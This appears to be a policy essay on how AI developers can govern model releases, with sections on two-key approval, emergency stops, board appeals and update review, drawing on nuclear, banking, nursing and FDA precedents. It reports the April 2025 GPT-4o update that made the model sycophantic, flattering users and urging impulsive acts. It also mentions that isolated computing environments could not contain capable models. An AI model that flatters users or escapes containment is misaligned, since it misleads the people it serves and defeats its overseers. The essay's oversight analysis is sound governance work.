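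Extra checkers didn't prevent a serious error in August 2007, when a bomber due to carry unarmed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana took off with nuclear warheads on six of them. Staff had changed which missiles would go but hadn't updated the documents that crews worked from. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), four groups should have verified the load before take-off. The crew that opened the store didn't check properly, and the other three groups didn't follow the procedure. A crew at Barksdale found the warheads when it checked the missiles after the flight.

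If four independent checkers each miss an error 20% of the time, all four will miss it about once in 625 cases. The crews at Minot were far from independent, because they all believed the missiles were unarmed. Some crews that the Defense Science Board questioned didn't think that "verify" meant a physical check. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover, with serial numbers, each time a bomber weapon passed between crews.

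### Two governments and one missile

Control of the Thor missiles that the United States placed in Britain is a closer model for a chief executive and a committee, because the two keyholders had different interests. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes a February 1958 agreement that made any launch a joint decision of the two governments. On each of the 60 missiles, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. The two officers received their orders through separate chains of command.

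The keys also had a political purpose. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government over how little control it had of American nuclear operations on British soil. Time magazine described newspaper pictures, meant to reassure the public, of an American major with the keys hanging from his neck.

The physical barrier was weaker than it looked. In 1960 a British launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. Another recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose faults. Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed a missile without American consent. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have armed one without British consent, because only one American took part in each launch. Engineers had apparently fixed the accidental-launch problems by the Cuban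 missile crisis of 1962, and the last Thors left service in August 1963.

The US Congress's atomic energy committee called American custody of nuclear weapons in NATO "fictional" and criticised the two-key control of Thor, according to a 1961 State Department summary published by the National Security Archive. A 1962 survey of allied bases, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (National Security Archive), found that American custodians at some air force sites didn't control access to the fenced areas where the weapons stood.

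Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India exposed the same weakness in the Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft already had the model, so it could go ahead alone. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker.

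### Dual control in banks

Banks use dual control mainly to prevent theft. Two employees each know half of a vault's combination, or one enters a payment and another approves it. This stops a lone thief and should catch some mistakes, but it fails if the two collude or share a password.

Requiring more than one person to approve a decision can also fail when everyone is honest. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. A federal trial court in New York found that three people had approved the payment. All three wrongly believed that the same software setting would keep the larger sum inside the bank.

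### When two nurses check a medicine

Hospital studies offer better evidence than famous accidents because researchers can count how many errors each kind of check misses. In an independent check, each nurse separately compares the medicine with the prescription. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other something that may influence the answer, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

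Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three were of good quality. Of those, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third recorded only whether nurses did the checks. In the studies that measured compliance, nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the double checks that hospital policy required.

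For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Of these, 36 (1%) got an independent double check and 92.5% got a primed one. The required checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each and had no significant effect on errors. When nurses chose to do a double check that wasn't required, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Choosing may have made them more attentive, or more careful nurses may have chosen to check.

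Studies of nurses suggest why required checks become hollow. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks when they were busy or interrupted, had no colleague free, or thought the risk was low. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the two-signature process "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A committee that has cleared ten harmless models could easily come to think the same way about the eleventh.

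Independent checks catch more errors. ECRI's *Independent double checks* lists a 2001 experiment in which such checks caught 95% of the errors researchers had planted in medication carts and pharmacy orders. In a randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, 82 nurses gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%.

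Only experienced nurses did better in pairs, catching 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a double check, which suggests that they relaxed because a colleague would look next.

### How shared mistakes weaken the second key

In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each missed 20% of dangerous models together missed only 4%. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

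q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

where *q* is the share that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation. With a *q* of 0.2 and a *ρ* of 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. One way to picture this is that half the time both reviewers rely on the same report and reach the same verdict, and the rest of the time they judge separately.

The table also assumes that each reviewer would release 90% of safe models, with the same correlation.

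| Correlation between the two reviewers | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% |

If the two reviewers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only 40% of the dangerous models that the first missed, compared with 80% if their judgments were uncorrelated. Correlation does reduce wrongful holds, but only because the second reviewer disagrees with the first less often.

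Pairs of nurses in the 2026 trial did about this badly. A single check missed 33.7% of errors, so two independent checks of the same quality should have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which fits a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses if they were as careful in pairs as they were alone. Some were less careful in pairs, so the true correlation was probably lower.

Requiring two approvals can be worse than requiring one if the reviewers become less careful and also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer expects the other to catch any problem and so misses 35% of dangerous models. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 24% of dangerous models get past both, compared with 20% for one careful reviewer working alone.

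### Keeping the keys independent

A company can reduce the correlation by separating the things that would lead the chief executive and the committee to the same answer.

| What to separate | What happens if they share it | A possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The chief executive picks people with the same view of the risk | Outside trustees or a separate board choose the committee |
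| Removal | A member who refuses a release may not be there for the next one | Only the appointing body can remove a member, and it publishes its reasons |
| Information | Both read one summary and miss the same flaw | The committee gets the raw results and can order its own tests |
| Pay | Both gain when a launch lifts the share price | Members get a fixed fee, with no shares or launch bonus |

Information is probably the hardest to separate, because the developer runs most of the tests. If the chief executive presents the case for release before the committee has formed a view, the committee will review the release with that case already in mind. It could instead record its judgment first and then hear from the chief executive, whose knowledge of the business might still change that judgment. The other three would be harder to separate if both decision-makers were officers of the same company,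 as at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on ordinary releases.

### When the keyholders disagree

If the committee approves a model and the chief executive refuses, the company needs no special procedure, since it doesn't have to launch every product it could. Deadlock is harder to handle when the chief executive wants to launch and the committee won't agree. The model then stays unreleased, as intended, but the chief executive will keep pressing for release, so the rules should include a formal way to contest the committee's decision.

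If the chief executive and the committee disagree, they could look for a limited release that both accept, as members of a tied committee might, or agree on a test result that would decide the question. An outside expert could also give an opinion, preferably someone both sides named before the dispute began. Referring the case to the full board would settle it, but if the board nearly always sides with the chief executive, the committee's consent is no longer really required.

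Adding a third keyholder and letting any two of the three release a model may sound fair, but it would let through more dangerous models. If the reviewers are independent and each misses 20% of dangerous models, the share released rises from 4% when two must both agree to about 10%. If the chief executive always favours release, the share rises from 20% to 36%, because the launch then needs only one of the other two to agree, and the chief executive could ask whichever seemed easier to persuade.

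### Objections to two keys

One objection is that the chief executive and the committee will each leave the hard thinking to the other, as some of the nurses did. To prevent this, the company could ask the committee to certify that the evidence shows an acceptable risk, and the chief executive to certify that the safeguards are running and that the model is the version the committee reviewed. It would then be clear who failed if something went wrong. But only one party would have checked each point, so the company couldn't multiply their error rates and expect a combined error rate of 4%. Both should therefore give their own written reasons on the main question, whether the model is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues recommend targeting double checks at higher-risk situations, and a company could likewise require the second approval only for major releases, so that it doesn't become a routine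 signature.

Another objection is that requiring both to agree could cause paralysis, and critics can point to the war in Bosnia. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) describes a "dual key" under which both the UN force commander and a NATO commander had to agree to air strikes. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Participants at a later conference agreed that the cumbersome system had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). It wasn't the only cause, as Rupert Smith, who had commanded the UN force, also blamed the lack of a clear political aim for using force.

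The danger in an AI release usually lies in going ahead, whereas in Bosnia it lay in doing nothing. A two-key rule therefore suits the decision to release a model much better than the decision to withdraw one. If both parties had to agree to switch off a dangerous model, either could keep it running by refusing. A two-key rule can also work quickly. From October 1961 the British kept at least 65% of the Thor missile force within 15 minutes of launch, because both keyholders were on duty and knew what to do. Even a fast two-key rule, though, wrongly holds back more releases than a rule that requires only one party's approval.

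The most serious objection is that a chief executive who can replace the committee's members effectively controls both decisions. The obvious remedy is to have someone else appoint the committee, and two smaller rules would help. An empty seat should never count as consent, and a newly appointed member shouldn't vote on a release that was already under review when their predecessor left. Even so, formal powers may not be enough in a serious dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A committee member thinking of refusing a popular launch would probably remember that, regardless of the company's rules on removal.

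## Who may overrule the safety body, and when?

A company can let one person stop a model in an emergency, because the committee can allow it again a few days later. An emergency release is harder to undo, so it needs a narrow trigger, an early end date and a review afterwards. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, and Anthropic promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions. Executives whose release the committee refuses may also appeal to the full board. If they can appeal refusals but nobody can appeal approvals, the board will release some dangerous models that the committee had refused, but it will not correct any the committee wrongly approved.

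### Stopping a model and releasing one

An emergency stop switches off a released model, or halts a launch or a test, before the committee has met. Suppose it costs the developer $10 million a day, ends after three days unless the committee extends it, and could prevent $10 billion of harm. It is worth ordering if the chance of that harm is above 0.3%. The engineer on duty at night can reasonably have this power, since waiting for a second opinion could do more harm than a false alarm. False alarms still do some harm, particularly if hospitals or security teams depend on the model, so the engineer should also be able to bring back the last version the committee approved.

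In an emergency release, the developer puts a model into use without the committee's usual consent. It launches without the committee's approval under affirmative approval, or before the committee's time to object ends under notify-and-wait.

A security fix is the most ordinary reason to want an emergency release, meaning one made without the safety body's approval. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot lets strangers read other users' conversations, and engineers finish a corrected version on a Saturday night. If every new version needs approval, the flawed one may stay in use until the safety body meets. But the company could also switch the chatbot off or go back to an older version, so it needs an emergency release only if both of those would do more harm.

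Urgent defensive use is a harder case. Attackers might be exploiting an unknown flaw in software that banks use, and an unreleased model could find and repair it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. The developer could give the software's maintainers access to the model for a week without launching it publicly.

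### How OpenAI has handled emergencies

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a fast track for severe risks that developed quickly. The team that ran the tests could ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair would coordinate an immediate response with the chief executive. The board was to receive the relevant documents without having to ask.

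The chief executive could already decide without the advisory group, as under the 2025 version, and could therefore launch a model without its advice even when there was no emergency.

The 2023 framework also called for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to practise responses and check whether they would hold up under business pressure. The 2025 version keeps the fast track, but OpenAI gave the drills lower priority than having testers continuously attack its safeguards. Those attacks can expose a weak safeguard, but they don't test whether the person on duty would dare to switch off a popular model.

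OpenAI's pause in work on Astra in August 2026 was a real emergency stop. The company announced it the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. The trigger was suitably low, because OpenAI didn't wait for proof of the danger. The pause was also narrow, since work that met the company's new security requirements could continue. OpenAI did not name the person or group that ordered it.

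OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had learned from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models. An emergency stop therefore has to cover internal work as well as public launches.

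OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes response teams that contain a safety incident and look for its cause, but it requires a retrospective only "if needed". When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under the same framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. This record is more useful in an emergency, because staff could use those conditions as ready-made triggers for a stop.

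### Terms for an override

The two kinds of override need different limits. The periods below are examples.

| Term | Emergency stop | Emergency release |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order it | Any one of several people on duty | Two named people, at least one from the committee |
| Trigger | A credible sign of serious harm | Serious harm that only the release would prevent |
| Time limit | Three days, unless the committee extends it | Seven days, after which access ends unless the committee approves |
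| Written reasons | Within a day | Before the release |
| Notice to the board | The same day | Before the release |
| Later review | By the committee, with no penalty for an honest false alarm | By someone who took no part in the decision |

If the committee doesn't meet within the three days, a stopped model comes back into use. A developer with a more dangerous model could instead keep the model off until the committee votes, but then one person could take a model away from its users for weeks.

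The end date of an emergency release matters even more. If executives could issue a new order whenever a seven-day order expired, they would never need the committee's consent, so only the committee should be able to renew one. A company should rule out emergency releases of downloadable models, because it can't end access to copies people have already downloaded.

Each additional person who can order a release alone weakens the rule, because the most impatient of them decides when to release. Letting more people stop a model mainly adds false alarms.

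### Emergency authorisation of medicines

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a drug, vaccine or medical test that has not met the usual standard for approval. The US health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA must then find that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. The product remains unauthorised unless the FDA acts, so this is still affirmative approval, but with a lower standard of evidence.

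Authorisations come with conditions and can be revoked. In March 2020 the FDA allowed doctors to give two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, to some hospital patients with COVID-19 who couldn't join a clinical trial. It revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, after evidence that the drugs were unlikely to work and reports of serious heart problems. In April 2021 it also revoked its authorisation for using the antibody treatment bamlanivimab on its own, because resistant variants of the virus had spread. The FDA needed less proof to revoke these authorisations than it would have needed to withdraw a drug under the 1938 drug law, which required new evidence that the drug was unsafe.

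The FDA fared worse when it dropped approval altogether. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests for COVID-19 once they had done their own checks and notified the agency. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the agency required the companies to apply for authorisation. Two senior FDA officials later called the March policy flawed.

The weakest part of this system is its lack of a time limit. Congress originally made the secretary's declaration expire after a year unless renewed, but removed that limit in 2013. The public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023, but the separate declaration behind the authorisations continued. An AI company could copy the rest of the system by letting two on-call committee members approve a short, restricted release on weaker evidence, but it should also include an expiry date like the one Congress removed.

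### Waivers before Challenger

NASA's shuttle programme shows how an exception can become routine. In July 1985, after a booster seal had failed on an earlier flight, Larry Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint". Under NASA's rules, the shuttle should then not fly until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it wouldn't recur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

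The Presidential Commission on the accident found that NASA required staff to report such constraints to the next level of management, but the managers there apparently did not know about this one. One person had therefore both imposed the hold and repeatedly lifted it.

A developer could prevent this by barring the person who wants the launch from granting the waiver, and by sending every waiver to the board. It could also limit how many waivers are granted. If a second model needs a waiver for the same weakness, the situation is no longer an emergency, and the committee should decide whether to change the standard.

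### When a rival releases first

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework contains a different kind of exception. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires for the same danger. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

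OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Safeguards also require extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which a careless rival would avoid.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two developers with the same clause from undercutting each other in turn. But both can still weaken their safeguards to follow a third developer without the clause, so the least careful company can set the level for everyone.

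The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. Suppose a rival's model leads to 100 serious attacks a year, and relaxed safeguards at OpenAI would add three. OpenAI might reasonably call that a small increase. But if ten developers reasoned the same way and each added three, there would be 30 more attacks a year.

Rivals can also affect a decision without this clause, because the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires an announcement when OpenAI lowers the safeguards it requires, but not when the group makes this ordinary judgment. Outsiders would find a change hard to spot in any case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that the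 framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy in which it promises less and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

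Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two promises to delay remain, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least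 as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but not necessarily to delay.

The two companies' rules differ most when the facts about rivals are unclear. OpenAI may relax its standard only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so it must keep the stricter standard while it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence it may proceed. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

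Critics reply that such conditions can excuse a developer most of the time. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, and companies are most tempted to cut corners in close races. A developer that speeds up whenever a careless rival does may also stop being the cautious one and give others the same excuse.

Anthropic requires board and trust approval when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, and it has kept some other restraints. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because of a comparison with rivals, it must publish that comparison, explain how it affected the decision and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

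These measures make the decision more visible, but a bad argument can still prevail after it is published. A stronger rule would treat an override based on a rival's release like any other override. The safety committee would confirm the facts, and the exception would expire after a few months or when the rival improved its safeguards.

### Whose committee is it?

A board normally creates a committee by delegating some of its own powers. Under Delaware law, the board can usually take those powers back, replace the committee's members or make the decision itself. Executives who dislike a refusal can therefore turn to the board even if the company's rules don't provide for an appeal. A formal appeal procedure mainly limits what the board may do.

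Directors can undo a limit they set for themselves. If a board resolves that it needs a two-thirds vote to reverse its safety committee, a simple majority may be able to repeal that resolution. The company can make the limit last by writing it into its charter, which directors generally can't amend without a shareholder vote, or into a contract with an outside party.

The position is different when the committee belongs to a separate nonprofit, as OpenAI's does. The company's directors did not delegate the committee's powers, so they have no general right to revoke them. They can ask the committee to reconsider a decision, but can reverse it only if the agreements between the two organisations allow this. Ignoring a decision would also be risky, because the nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors.

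The nonprofit's own board is a more natural place for an appeal, but in September 2026 nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. Excluding those directors would leave only Zico Kolter and perhaps Paul Christiano, who both sit on the committee whose decision would be appealed.

### Three kinds of appeal

Suppose the safety committee refuses to release a model, and five of the company's nine directors would release it. Whether the model is released depends on what the rules allow the directors to decide.

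| Type of appeal | What the board asks | Result when directors favour release five to four |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh decision | Should the company release this model? | Released |
| Procedural review | Did the committee follow its rules? | Stays unreleased, unless the committee made a procedural error |
| Two-thirds majority | Do at least six of nine directors want to reverse the refusal? | Stays unreleased |

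Letting the directors decide afresh corrects the widest range of mistakes, including a good-faith misreading of the evidence. But it makes the committee's refusal little more than advice whenever executives contest it. The directors may also know less about the model than the committee does, and they may care more about launching it.

Procedural review protects the committee's judgment. The board could send a case back if the committee had no quorum, let a member with a conflict of interest vote or did not read half the file. It could not release the model just because it disagreed with the committee about the danger. But a careful committee can still be wrong, and the developer's only remedy is then new evidence. Directors might also call any conclusion they dislike a procedural error, so the rules should list the errors that count.

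Letting a supermajority of the board overrule the safety body allows it to correct a mistake that most directors can see. The US Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto, and has done so for only about 7% of the bills that presidents returned with objections. A company's board is usually much less divided than Congress. If the chief executive chose most of the directors, six votes out of nine may be hardly harder to get than five. The requirement would restrain the board more if some of the six votes had to come from directors whom management did not choose.

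### Appeals that run one way

A developer has no reason to contest an approval, so if only the developer can appeal, the board will hear only about refusals. In the earlier arithmetic, a committee of five that needs three votes releases 5.8% of dangerous models and 99.1% of safe ones when everyone votes. Suppose the board makes a fresh decision in every appeal and would release 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, the earlier figures for a single reviewer. Those figures suit directors who all read the same papers and share an interest in the launch.

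| Which decisions go to the board | Dangerous models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| Every refusal | 24.6% | 99.9% |
| Every approval | 1.2% | 89.2% |
| Every decision | 20% | 90% |

When only refusals go to the board, it can release dangerous models that the committee had stopped, and the share of dangerous models released more than quadruples. If 2% of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, appeals lead to the release of about 75 more safe models and 38 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is less than about twice as bad as holding back a safe one.

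The example assumes that the board learns nothing from the committee's refusal. Directors who took the refusal seriously would release fewer dangerous models, but a one-way appeal can't bring the number below what the committee alone would release. Even a board that released 5% of the dangerous models it saw would raise the share of dangerous models released from 5.8% to 10.5%. The developer could raise that share further by appealing again with a slightly different model, so the rules should require new evidence for a second appeal.

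The arithmetic doesn't support sending every decision to the board either, because the board is less accurate than the committee it would replace. In a better two-way appeal, only committee members who voted against a release and the head of the company's safety staff could appeal the approval. The company would have to hold the model back for a few days to give them time to appeal and, if they did, until the board ruled. Otherwise, it could launch the model before the directors met.

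Two-way appeals also treat members more evenly. If the board can reverse refusals but not approvals, only members who say no risk a public defeat. If the board never rules on an appeal, the committee's decision should stand, since executives could otherwise get a refused model released by keeping the appeal off the board's agenda.

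## How can either rule cope with models that are updated every few weeks?

A safety body can keep up by voting on major changes and letting smaller ones go ahead after notice, or within limits it approved beforehand. Medical-device regulators already mix the rules like this. The weak point is that the developer usually decides which changes are small, and it gains from choosing the lighter review. OpenAI expected an April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, but had to withdraw it within days.

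### Nine launches in 24 weeks

Anthropic's launches in 2026 show how quickly new models follow one another. The dates come from the company's *Release notes*, except the last, which comes from its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Claude models launched | Days since the previous launch |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 |
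| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 9 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 |

A committee that reviewed each model in the two weeks before its launch would have had two reviews open at once for most of the second half of September. If each review took 20 hours per member, reviewing the nine launches would have taken each member about one working day a week, on top of their other jobs.

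Developers also make many smaller changes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list ten changes to the company's models or their settings between 10 January and 18 March 2026, not counting retirements. One trimmed teaser phrases from a model's replies. Another shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two settings. OpenAI unintentionally shortened it at a third setting as well, and corrected the mistake in February.

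A committee that had to approve every update would either build up a queue, as the EPA did with new chemicals, or start signing without reading. A veto avoids the queue but makes it easier for members to stay silent. In the earlier five-member example, if too many notices cut each member's chance of responding from 0.6 to 0.3, a veto needing three objections would let through 91% of dangerous models instead of 54%.

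### How the FDA sorts medical devices

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* outlines. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full premarket approval, which requires evidence from the company that they are safe and effective. For most medium-risk devices, the company only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. This is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law.

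| Route | What it covers | If the FDA says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The company must wait |
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on sale | The company must wait |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | The company must wait |
| 30-day notice | Some manufacturing changes to approved devices | The company may go ahead |
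| Exemption | Many of the simplest devices | No review takes place |

A company can't sell a device that needs clearance until the FDA clears it, even though the formal name for clearance is "premarket notification". The 30-day notice, by contrast, is notify-and-wait. A company that changes how it makes an approved device can start selling the result after 30 days unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate, in which case the FDA can require a fuller application. The company first decides which route its change belongs on, but the FDA can move it to the slower one.

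Far more devices go through clearance than through full approval. The GAO counted about 12,000 clearances in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, compared with about 170 approvals of original applications for high-risk devices. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious injury or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 had gone through clearance and 21 through full approval.

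Those recall figures, which critics of clearance often cite, are hard to interpret. There were about 70 clearances for every approval but only about four recalled cleared devices for every recalled approved one, so an approved device was much more likely to face a serious recall. That doesn't make approval the worse rule, because approved devices such as pacemakers are more likely to kill someone when faulty than cleared devices such as thermometers.

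### How comparisons drift

A better-founded criticism is that small differences add up when each device only has to resemble an earlier one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces an artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

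Full approval doesn't prevent drift either, because companies can change an approved device by filing supplements to the original application. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals and 5,829 approved supplements for pacemakers and similar heart implants between 1979 and 2012.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its rules let the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests fall by up to two percentage points with each update. After ten updates, the rate could be 20 points lower without any update having broken the rule. If the developer instead compares every update with the last version the committee approved, the rate can't fall more than two points below that version's.

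### Change plans for medical AI

Makers of medical AI also want to retrain their products after launch. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI devices as of 2018, and *AEGIS* reports more than 1,500 by June 2026. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can make the planned changes without applying again.

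The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, asks for a list of planned changes, the tests each one must pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The changes should be specific, limited in number, and within the device's intended use. The FDA accepts plans only through review routes that require its affirmative decision, so a plan can't take effect just because the agency hasn't responded.

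*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original, for both detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. Its makers had to test it on patients whose data they hadn't used in training and check that it did no worse than the previous version for particular patient groups. The fixed targets limit drift over successive updates, and comparing versions by patient group could reveal a decline that an overall average would hide.

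The maker decides whether a change fits the plan and records its reasoning. If it wrongly decides that a significant change fits, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. The plans also partly address drifting comparisons. A rival that wants to use the device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Once the FDA clears a later application covering the changed device, however, rivals can use the changed version.

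Few makers have used change plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, all from 2024, 28 had one. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define them.

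### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

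Results on the usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the expert testers' unease against the good results and positive user feedback and chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

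The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block the launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

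An approval rule or a veto might still have let this update through. A committee that saw the same good results might have approved it, and a two-week notice period would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the testers' doubts. An update that leaves experienced testers uneasy should therefore get a fuller review, even if the testers can't explain why.

OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to o4-mini after less than a week. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content, which suggests that the purpose of a change doesn't reliably predict its effects.

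### Approval for large changes, notice for small ones

The simplest mixed design requires the committee's approval for a model that reaches a new capability level, and only notice for smaller changes. Google already requires approval only for models that reach its critical levels. A developer could add a seven-day notice period for everything else, during which any committee member could demand a full review.

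The developer usually runs the tests that determine which level a model has reached. It might choose an easier test or split one large change into several small ones. Comparing each version with the last approved one catches split changes, and random checks can catch misclassified updates. If a developer sends 50 notices a year and five of them should have been submitted for approval, a committee that examines ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five.

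### Limits approved in advance

A committee could also borrow the FDA's change plan. It would approve a model along with a list of permitted changes, such as to tone or speed, and the tests every new version must pass. The developer could then release any version that met those terms. Members would study one plan carefully instead of skimming 20 notices. The developer would classify each change against written criteria.

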